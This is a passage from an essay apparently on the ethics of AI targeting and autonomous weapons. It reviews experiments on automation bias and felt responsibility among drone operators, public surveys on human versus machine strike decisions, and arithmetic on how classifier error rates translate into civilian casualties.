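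That is an estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. The drones with better software may also have had better pilots or easier targets, and the companies that sell the software have reason to advertise high figures. But even a much smaller improvement would matter to civilians in a city, because a drone that misses its target can kill people where it comes down, as happened in Zaporizhzhia.

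A hit rate doesn't measure misidentification. If the pilot has mistaken a farm truck for a military one, better steering makes the farmer's death more likely. To count wrong strikes, we would also need to know how often the marked object was a lawful target and how often the software lost it and switched to something else. No army has published either figure for these drones. Lavender's 10% is the only reported rate of wrong selection in any of these cases, and it comes from anonymous officers describing a check that no outsider has seen.

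Self-steering can also make the pilot's last chance to change her mind come earlier. With a steady video link, she might see a child beside the truck in the final seconds and turn the drone away. If the link fails after she has marked the truck, the drone keeps flying toward it, so she needs to have looked for the child before then.

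## Experiments on people in the operator's position

The officers who described Lavender said that their approval added almost nothing, but no outsider can check how many mistaken names they approved. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can give participants bad advice and count how often they accept it. But experiments are less realistic, because nobody dies and the participants are usually students, cadets or members of the public.

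### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, took people through a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. At each one:

1. The participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph showed whether it contained enemies or civilians.
2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried, and how confident she was.
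3. A robot gave its opinion. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not she was right.
4. The participant answered again, and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs, but the researchers didn't tell them it was guessing. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing wasn't a safe choice.

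| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The online participants would have done better by tossing a coin to settle each disagreement with the robot. The random advice reduced their accuracy this much because their first answers were usually right. If someone is right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts her at random is right in only 35% of those disagreements.

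The robot's agreement was just as worthless, but people who kept their answer after hearing it became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. An approver who thinks the pickup looks hostile, and then sees that the software has also marked it, may become more confident for an equally bad reason.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. A plain targeting display might therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

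These participants weren't necessarily foolish to defer to the robot. Those who changed their answers had started out less confident than those who didn't, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring makes sense if you can't remember a symbol and your partner says it can process the images, provided your partner is usually right. The robot wasn't, but the participants couldn't find that out because they never learned which answers had been correct. Someone who approves strikes has the same problem if her army assesses them only from the air.

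More reassuringly, people were less willing to change a first answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", so the robot was less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

The task tested memory for symbols, which is very different from interpreting live video, and Holbrook and colleagues say it wasn't meant to resemble real military procedures. The experiment also had no group that took advice from a person, so we can't tell how much of the effect was specific to machines.

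### Labels that cadets ignored

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got a very different result from 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past a member of the patrol. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadet could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip finish. The orders allowed cadets to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

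Some clips had boxes and labels on the screen that imitated object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither their presence nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly.

In one of the two series of clips, the cadets made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and a mistake about the camera meant shooting someone who posed no threat. The article gives model coefficients rather than percentages. If they come from an ordinary logistic regression, then with the clearer video the cadets were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle and 29% of the time when he had a camera.

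So doing well without the labels wasn't why the cadets ignored them. A correct label might have saved the person with the camera, but it made no detectable difference. In the other series, the cadets were about 95% correct with the clearer video, by the same calculation, which left little for the labels to improve.

The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers don't claim that such labels never matter. They suggest that the cadets discounted the labels because the instructions included a warning that the labels might be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said that it made mistakes.

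### Why some people defer and others don't

The difference most likely comes from what people could see when they decided. The Australian cadets had the stranger and the label on the screen together. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but the symbol they needed had disappeared before the robot gave its opinion, so more time wouldn't have helped them much. An approver with ten minutes and the original video of the pickup can look again at the long objects in the back, but if she has only a score and a map reference, all she can do in that time is consider whether to trust the score.

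The form and timing of the advice may also have mattered. Holbrook's robot answered the same question the participant had to answer, and when it disagreed with her, it repeated this just before she decided whether to fire. The Australian labels only identified what was on the screen, so the cadet still had to decide whether the person was a threat.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the software's recommendation, because similar measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. That seems sensible, but their participants had already chosen an answer and still abandoned most of the answers that differed from the robot's. Someone working through a list of proposed targets is in a worse position, because she knows the software's recommendation before she has formed a view.

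Familiarity with AI also affects how people respond to its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or from software. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the researchers described the AI.

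This suggests that a short introductory course could make approvers worse at their job, by teaching them enough to trust the software but not enough to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn didn't test this directly, though. They measured what people already knew rather than training some of them and not others, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The sample also came from the general public rather than from targeting staff.

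Military training doesn't obviously protect against bad advice either. The Australian cadets ignored the software, but cadets elsewhere have followed it.

### Feeling less responsible

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) measured how responsible people feel when software advises them. In their pilot study, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators looking at a simplified radar display. When an enemy appeared, the cadets could attack or hold back. If they held back, five allied soldiers died. In the hard cases, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of dying.

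For example, if 20 allies each had a 40% chance of dying, an attack would kill eight of them on average, so holding back meant lower expected losses. Each cadet did the task with three levels of help: a basic visual aid, a scale that also showed the risk to allies, and a yes-or-no recommendation based on the lowest expected losses. After each stage, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100.

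| Help from the system | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all trials | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Basic visual aid | 94.1% | 84 |
| Risk scale added | 92.6% | 72 |
| Recommendation added | 95.8% | 59 |

Cadets felt significantly less responsible when the visual aid came with a risk scale or a recommendation than when they had the visual aid alone. They attacked in 54% of the hard cases, and the level of help had no significant effect on how often they attacked. They made more low-loss choices with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but not significantly more than with the visual aid alone.

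People who feel less responsible might take less care, but the pilot study couldn't properly test this. The recommendation always favoured the choice with the lowest expected losses (apart from one case where the two choices were equal), so a cadet who followed it blindly would have seemed to decide very well. The victims were also allied soldiers, and a cadet might weigh the lives of farm workers in a pickup differently.

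In a later Belgian experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators and weighed an attack against the risk of collateral damage. They worked sometimes without AI, sometimes with an aggressive AI adviser and sometimes with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either AI than with none. A cautious adviser therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the operator may still feel that part of the decision belongs to the machine.

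The researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, indirectly by asking how much time seemed to pass between an action and its result. The gap tends to feel shorter when people act on purpose. In the 2025 experiment, this measure suggested a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. Cadets can apparently have a strong sense of causing something while accepting less responsibility for it.

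These results don't show how responsible the cadets actually were. If software does the arithmetic, people may be right to feel that the decision was less their own. But at every level of help, the cadets in the pilot saw the evidence, could refuse and pressed the key, so most of the reasons for holding an approver responsible still applied to them. Riesen wanted autonomous weapons to spare soldiers the burden of blame, and these cadets seem to have felt some of that relief while still making the decisions.

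### Advice about whose lives to risk

An approver may also have to decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth, and advice can influence that judgement too. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 American cadets who spent three months working with an adviser on command exercises. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

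The cadets then considered a written dilemma with five options, which ranged between sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians and doing the reverse. After they chose, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Later it recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. By the end, about a third of all the cadets favoured civilians more than they had at the start, and only one favoured them less.

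Several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but those in the group with the robot still changed their minds about as often as those in the group with the human. In a dissertation on moral dilemmas outside the military, Wolff likewise found that advice from AI and advice from people had comparable influence. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. People can also rely too heavily on human advisers, as the commander at Uruzgan did. Software differs in that every approver who uses it gets advice from the same source, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

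The cadets' changes of mind may be less alarming than they look. The second recommendation was closer to what most of them had originally wanted. All of them received advice, so we cannot tell how many would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The dilemma was also about how to trade lives in general, and nobody had to pick out a target.

### What people assume about strangers

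An approver who resists the software falls back on her own judgement, which has biases of its own. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch report five studies with 2,204 participants, none of whom had any advice from AI. In the first, 464 Americans read about a pilot in Iraq who could bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State member known for making chemical weapons. A second person inside would also die. The researchers varied only what they said about this second person, and asked whether the pilot should fire:

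| The second person | Said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Another Islamic State soldier | 77.9% |
| Someone about whom nothing is known | 58.5% |
| A civilian farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| An innocent civilian farmer | 24.2% |

Participants treated the stranger more like the soldier than the innocent farmer, although nothing in the story suggested that he was probably an enemy. His figure is nearly two-thirds of the way from the farmer's to the soldier's, and participants rated him more deserving of death than anyone except the second soldier. The law of war requires that a person be presumed a civilian when their status is in doubt.

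The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the study with 271 Americans in 2020, after news coverage of the Islamic State had died down. They also found it with a fictional war. People who thought that war shouldn't distinguish between soldiers and civilians supported bombing more. British participants held that view less than Americans did and were less willing to bomb.

These participants were members of the public saying what a pilot in a story should do, and a trained crew might do better. But the Australian cadets, who had military training and explicit orders not to fire without identifying a threat, erred in the same direction and shot at people holding cameras.

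This bias could be dangerous when combined with targeting software. Suppose the software marks the driver of the pickup as a known attacker and leaves the three passengers unlabelled. The approver may assume that anyone travelling with an attacker is probably one too. A later audit might miss the mistake, because the software would not have mislabelled the passengers and the approver would not have overruled it. A display that marked unidentified people as presumed civilians might help, but the Australian cadets' indifference to labels is a reason to test it first.

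### What it means to require human approval

Holbrook's participants made every decision to fire themselves, after a reminder that the choice was theirs, so the procedure met the rule that a human must approve every strike. Yet they reversed their position on whether to fire in more than 60% of the cases where a robot with no information disagreed with them. An army could likewise report truthfully that a person had approved all of its strikes, even if its software had in effect chosen the targets.

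The rule protects the people in the pickup only if the approver can tell when the software is wrong and then acts on it. Holbrook's participants often had the right answer and gave it up. The Australian cadets kept to their own judgement, which protected them well against wrong labels but left their own mistakes uncorrected when the labels were right. Telling approvers to be more sceptical would lead them to give up fewer right answers but also to reject more correct labels.

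If the approver and the software make the same mistake, the rule only makes the strike look better supported than it is.

An army could test its own approvers during exercises by slipping targets it knows to be wrong into the normal stream of proposals, at the normal pace, and counting how many they reject. It would also need to count the correct proposals they reject, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the first count. None of the experiments described here did this with professional targeting staff using their everyday software, so Holbrook's 60% and the Australians' apparent indifference may not hold in a real headquarters.

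The results also bear on the argument about acting for the right reasons. The students in Holbrook's laboratory who deferred to the robot reported final confidence of only about 48 out of 100, so many of them were still unsure whether the robot was right. A student who switched to "enemies" only because the robot disagreed, and then fired, had no reason of her own to kill the people in that building.

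## Experiments and surveys on how outsiders judge the two kinds of strike

Psychologists and political scientists have asked people with no part in a strike whether it matters to them if a human or a machine decides. Their answers can't prove that the difference matters morally, but some philosophical arguments rely on reactions like these, so it helps to know how strong they are and what causes them. Sparrow cites public hostility to robots that kill, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser appeal to our unease about sending a sociopath to war.

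### Blame for firing and for holding fire

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, compares how people judge humans and machines facing the same dilemma, based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would prevent an attack but might kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but the final decision belongs to a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent. Each of 720 online participants read about one of these deciders either launching the missile or cancelling the strike, then said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the decider deserved, from 0 to 100.

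Many participants wouldn't judge a machine morally at all. They explained their answers with phrases such as "it's a machine", which led the researchers to conclude that 29% denied moral agency to the AI and 51% denied it to the drone. Most of these people gave the machine little or no blame. The researchers left them out of the analysis, so the results describe only people who accept that a machine can make a moral decision. This is how many of the rest called the decision wrong:

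| Decider | Launched the missile | Cancelled the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 15% | 26% |
| Drone or AI (average) | 28% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Participants blamed the pilot less than the machines for launching the strike and more for cancelling it. The differences were small, but they appeared again when the researchers compared a pilot with an AI in a second experiment with 549 people.

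Participants didn't think the machines should decide differently, though. In later experiments, the researchers asked what the decider should do before they revealed its decision, and 80% to 83% of participants supported launching for each of the three.

Malle and colleagues think people excuse the pilot because they see him as part of a chain of command. A pilot who launches follows his commanders' decision, while one who cancels goes against it. People may not see a machine as having superiors in the same way. To test this, the researchers told some participants that the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the authorised pilot got only 8.5 points more. This fits the explanation, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In a later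 summary of this research, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) put more weight on people's ability to imagine the pilot's decision, which leads them to grant him justifications they don't grant the machine.

If the chain-of-command explanation is right, these results give little support to those who value a human decision. Participants judged a pilot who fired more leniently because they thought he was carrying out other people's decision. They judged him most harshly when he used the freedom Leveringhaus values, the freedom not to fire.

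The experiment also differs from the pickup comparison in that other people had already selected the compound and approved the strike, so the machine only decided whether to go ahead.

### Who may make the decision

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked about permission rather than blame. In their military scenario, an American drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either a computer system called CompNet or an officer called Colonel Jones decides to fire. This scenario is closer to the pickup case because the decider must act on a possible match and nobody else has approved the target.

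In one version, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In the other, it kills him and slightly injures a few bystanders. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. Across both versions, the average rating was 3.53 for the colonel and 1.90 for the computer. The good outcome raised the ratings but didn't significantly change the gap between the colonel and the computer.

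The scenario described the colonel as able to feel compassion and CompNet as unable to, which might have produced the gap by itself. But when the researchers left those descriptions out of the version with the dead children, the colonel still scored 2.77 and CompNet 1.65.

Bigman and Gray attribute the gap in acceptability to people wanting a decider with a mind. They distinguish agency, the ability to think and plan, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain and fear. Participants thought CompNet had some agency but almost no experience, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap.

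That evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants rated the decider's mind after they had judged the decision. They also attributed more mind to the same deciders when the strike succeeded, so their opinion of the strike may have affected their opinion of the decider's mind. A further experiment gives better support, because the researchers described only the colonel and varied how well he could think and feel. Participants found it more acceptable for him to decide when he had a high capacity for feeling (3.24) than when he had a low one (2.76), and his capacity for thinking made a similar difference. So people seem to apply the same requirement to human beings, which fits Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's argument about the capacity to value life.

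In the drone scenarios, participants knew how the strike had ended but not how likely each decider had been to get it wrong, so they could have thought that CompNet was reckless and got lucky. Bigman and Gray did state the success rates in a medical scenario about whether a child should have a risky operation. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95%.

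But that change appeared only when people compared the two directly. Other participants rated either a doctor or a computer, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A success rate of 95% made no significant difference to their ratings, and the expert computer scored slightly lower than the average doctor, so they apparently didn't use the average they had been given.

In the same scenario, 64 of 100 people wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. People evidently like having software propose and a person approve. But they had no reason to imagine a doctor approving the computer's advice in 20 seconds, the time one officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets.

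### Choosing between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) came closest to the matched comparison. The study asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations-backed force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit or one in which a computer program decides. Both drones keep the troops out of danger, and both could hit civilians mistaken for insurgents.

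With no further information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read that data from earlier operations showed either an equal risk of misidentification or a higher risk for the piloted drone. The article gives odds ratios for these groups, from which we can estimate the percentages if the statistical models had no other variables:

| What participants read about misidentification | Preferred the autonomous drone |
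|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 7% |
| Equal risk | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher risk for the piloted drone | about 60% |
| Much higher risk for the piloted drone | about 65% |

The scenario in the second row closely resembles the two pickup strikes, and nearly nine in ten people chose the human pilot. Participants had to pick one drone, so the figure doesn't show how strongly they felt. Someone with a very slight preference for a human counted the same as someone horrified by the alternative. The third row is a better indication of strength, because a modest difference in accuracy was enough to reverse the choice for roughly half the participants.

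Most participants who got no information about risk seem to have assumed that software would make more mistakes than a pilot. A separate group of 300 people put the risk of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choice, most people in the no-information group who preferred the pilot mentioned errors. A few gave reasons of principle. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

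Concerns about responsibility had little apparent effect on support for autonomous drones. Some participants read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this didn't make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey of 1,037 people, 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

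The evidence on dignity is mixed. In that survey, 41% said that being killed by the program was less ethical than being killed by the pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. In the main experiment, people who scored high on concern for dignity were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. Some correlation was to be expected, however, because one of the three questions behind that score was whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, which is almost the same as asking whether people oppose autonomous weapons.

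A preference between drones is also not quite a moral judgement. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, asked Americans separately about approval, ethics and blame for a strike that killed civilians.

Accuracy also affects opinion outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to a summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

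### What polls measure

Opinion polls usually ask about autonomous weapons without offering an alternative. In an Ipsos survey across 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Support varied widely between countries, and in India half of respondents were in favour and 37% against.

A later Ipsos poll also found 61% opposed and asked these people why. Rosendorf and colleagues report that 66% of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, and 53% said they would be unaccountable. This is compatible with an experiment in which most people switched to the autonomous drone once it was safer, if a large minority objects on principle and most of the other opponents are worried about mistakes. The opponents who cited a moral line were about 40% of all respondents in the poll. In the experiment, which involved different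 people, an estimated 35% or so still chose the pilot when he was much more likely to hit civilians.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran one of the first polls on autonomous weapons in 2013, and found that 55% of Americans opposed them. Horowitz repeated a version of her question in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Opposition weakened substantially when he asked some people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised his method in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, and pointed out that a majority of the military personnel in her own survey had opposed the weapons. Horowitz answered on the same blog, in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that a question like hers doesn't separate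 opposition to autonomous weapons from opposition to all weapons.

Horowitz is right about the mixing, but opinions given under favourable assumptions are weak evidence of what people think when the weapons have no advantage. The equal-risk group in the Nigerian scenario avoids both problems. Everyone in that group had to choose a drone, and neither drone was described as more accurate, yet participants still preferred a human decision.

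In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the largest recent survey, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from decision support with no lethal role to fully autonomous lethal force, which had the least support in every country.

The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how hawkish they were. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. People's views of military AI may therefore depend more on their experience with chatbots than on their thoughts about war. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest some may regard military AI as a dangerous necessity.

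### How much the public's reaction should count

Someone who prefers a human pilot has a good reason to reconsider after learning that the pilot kills more civilians, so a change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean the original one was confused. The change shows that most people don't treat human selection as an absolute requirement, though they may still value it.

Shifts in opinion are more troubling when nothing relevant has changed. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public*, warn that emotional wording and descriptions that make robots seem human can bias surveys about these weapons. Malle and colleagues may have encountered a similar problem. In their third experiment, they called the drone "autonomous" only at its first mention, and the difference in blame between drone and pilot was no longer significant. If one adjective can have that effect, the exact size of the difference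 is weak moral evidence. The general preference for a human is better supported because it appeared across several scenarios and ways of asking.

Sparrow's argument from respect depends on most people seeing killing by robot as contemptuous, whether or not they have good grounds. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022) points out that he relied on Carpenter's survey, which recorded people's opposition but not their reasons. Opponents might have been pacifists or doubted the technology. The experiments weaken his argument further, since many people gave up their opposition when the software was more accurate, and most saw no difference in dignity.

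Purves and Jenkins object, more basically, that public aversion should carry weight only if there are good moral reasons behind it. An example in the 2022 article supports them. Suppose a country at war asks its enemy not to send soldiers of colour, because its people would find it degrading to be killed by them. Nobody should respect that request, however sincere.

The article's second example makes their position look too strict. This time the country asks the enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, because it believes copper contaminates the soul. If other ammunition works just as well, ignoring the request would be needlessly disrespectful, even though the belief is a superstition. But this reason to comply is weak, and it is outweighed if copper bullets would end the war sooner with less suffering. The article concludes that public revulsion at autonomous weapons gives us a similarly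 weak reason not to use them.

That seems about right, and in the matched pickup strikes even a weak reason matters, because nothing outweighs it. If most people regard the software's choice as disrespectful, that counts in favour of the crew, but it wouldn't justify calling the software's strike a grave wrong.

An insult depends partly on how the person insulted would take it. But the participants in these experiments lived in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Germany and China, and most were Americans imagining strikes by their own side or its allies. Nobody asked people who live under drones in Yemen or Gaza whether they would rather have a crew or a program choose the target. They might care a great deal or find the question absurd.

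## Whether greater accuracy can make up for the loss of human judgement

People who live under drones might give up having a human decide if that made them less likely to be killed by mistake. We can't tell from the matched pickup strikes whether they should, because both strikes carry the same chance of misidentification. Suppose instead that the software is more accurate than the crew.

### Machines without fear or anger

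The roboticist who proposed the ethical governor thinks machines could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure of a target.
- Its sensors may come to detect things that people can't, for instance through walls.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its decisions.
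- It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias that sets in under stress.
- It can combine more information, faster, before firing.
- It could watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations.

His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents.

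But the survey covered troops on the ground, and most of these answers concern attitudes rather than killings. A remote crew already has several of the advantages on Arkin's list, since it isn't in danger and could use the same sensors. In the case of the pickup, the software's main remaining advantages are speed and freedom from scenario fulfillment. Avoiding scenario fulfillment matters a great deal, because a very similar error occurred in both Uruzgan and Kabul.

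Arkin's claim is also more modest than it sounds. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expected machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He had in mind wars between states rather than counterinsurgency, where forces may encounter a pickup full of men of unknown allegiance. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, but thought there might be a moral imperative to use them if they ever did better than people.

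French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, reply that people trust automated systems too much and that the systems inherit human faults. One of their examples is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They say the ship's Aegis system misidentified the plane as a fighter and that nobody in a command crew of 18 disagreed.

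Arkin uses the same disaster as an example of scenario fulfillment, a human failing. The US Navy's inquiry fits his account better, because it found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. But the inquiry doesn't show that Aegis would have held fire by itself. It may show only that accurate data doesn't help much if the people reading it expect an attack.

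Much of French and Lindsay's evidence concerns people who rely on software, so it counts against a hurried human approver at least as much as against an autonomous weapon. Their point that software can inherit human faults is a better answer to Arkin. In a video-game experiment they describe, participants under time pressure were more likely to mistake an unarmed person for an armed one if the person was Black than if the person was white. If people with that bias label the training images, a classifier can learn the bias even though it feels no anger or fear.

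French and Lindsay also worry that people who stop making ethical decisions will become worse at them. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars, then restored the training so that sailors would have a backup and could notice when satellite navigation had gone wrong. Similarly, a crew that has spent five years watching software choose targets may not notice when the software starts choosing badly, so the loss of human judgement can also reduce accuracy.

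### How 99% can mean 35% civilians

Suppose that a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2% are combatants. A classifier finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1% of the civilians. (All these numbers are invented.)

1. There are 20,000 combatants, and the classifier flags 18,000 of them.
2. There are 980,000 civilians, and it flags 9,800 of them.
3. So it flags 27,800 people in total, and 35% of them are civilians.

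The manufacturer could truthfully say that the software classifies 99% of civilians correctly, and nearly 99% of all adults. But a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of adults, because only 2% of them are combatants.

The share of civilians on the list depends heavily on where the army uses the software. If 10% of the adults were combatants, the same classifier would produce a list with about 9% civilians. To get the list down to 10% civilians in the original city, the classifier's developers would have to cut the share of civilians it wrongly flags from 1% to about 0.2%.

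Later lists also contain a larger share of civilians. Once the army has killed or captured everyone flagged, only 2,000 combatants remain among about 970,000 civilians. Suppose commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets, and the software flags half of the remaining combatants and another 1% of the civilians. The new list has 1,000 combatants and about 9,700 civilians, so 91% of the people on it are civilians.

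### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

A human check can remove some of these mistakes before anyone fires, while a larger number of strikes adds more of them. If the check never blocks a correct strike, then:

wrongful strikes = proposed strikes × error rate × (1 − share of errors the human check catches)

Here are three invented campaigns:

| Campaign | Proposed strikes | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrongful strikes |
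|---|---|---|---|---|
| People select the targets | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Software selects, with an equally good check | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Software selects, with a weaker check | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 45 |

In the second campaign, the software's error rate is 5%, half the 10% rate of the first, but the army strikes ten times as often, so it carries out five times as many wrongful strikes. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to match the number of wrongful strikes in the first campaign.

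A defender of the software could answer that the second campaign also hits 950 real targets, compared with 90 in the first. At the first campaign's rates, people would make about 53 wrongful strikes in hitting that many. So the software spares civilians if winning the war takes 950 correct strikes, but not if commanders order the extra strikes mainly because they have become easy. Testing the software can't settle which of these is true.

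The third campaign shows how much the approver's review depends on what she can see. Suppose four in five errors come from bad data, such as a phone that has changed hands or an old record that lists a school as a military site. To find these, she needs evidence from another source, because rechecking the same record won't reveal them. Without it, even if she catches half of the other errors, she catches only 10% of the total. She may catch fewer, since people check less when they have an automated aid. In a flight-simulator study that French and Lindsay describe, people with an aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97%.

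### Reliable for what, and for whom

The formula is too simple because it treats the error rate as a fixed property of the software. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that we should judge a system's reliability for a particular task and a particular user. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out.

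Wood's other example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it. Such missiles generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, the missile has worked as its makers said it would. Wood blames the commander for using it in the wrong place.

So the right comparison seems to be between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. But if reliability depends on the user, a weapon that worked well for skilled testers may do much worse with a tired officer who has 200 targets to get through. Wood's approach could also make it too easy to blame the officer, even though an army that knows its officers will be tired should test the weapon with tired officers.

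Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, similarly thinks the answer varies with the type of system. An autonomous munition that a person fires at a known kind of target may differ little from today's missiles. An armed drone that patrols in search of insurgents is riskier because it relies more on the machine to tell people apart. Software that plans whole operations could act in ways its users can't predict. Horowitz noted that arguments about accuracy supported both sides and that good evidence was scarce because most of the weapons didn't exist yet. Some now exist, but armies still don't publish evidence about their accuracy.

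Zając (2024) opposes a general ban but argues that the weapons' supporters must prove that the weapons comply with the law of war. He wants each model tested in conditions that realistically reproduce where and how it is meant to be used, and he suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail. He expects armies and manufacturers to press for lower standards when that happens.

To compare software fairly with a crew, testers would need at least the following:

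- Both should judge the same cases, with the information and the time they would have in a real operation.
- The cases should contain a realistic share of combatants. A test set that is half combatants would hide the problem in the city example.
- Someone must establish who the people really were without relying on the video or records under test.
- The cases should include targets that crews declined to attack.
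- Some of the enemies should be trying to fool the system.
- The results should show which people each side gets wrong, as well as how many.

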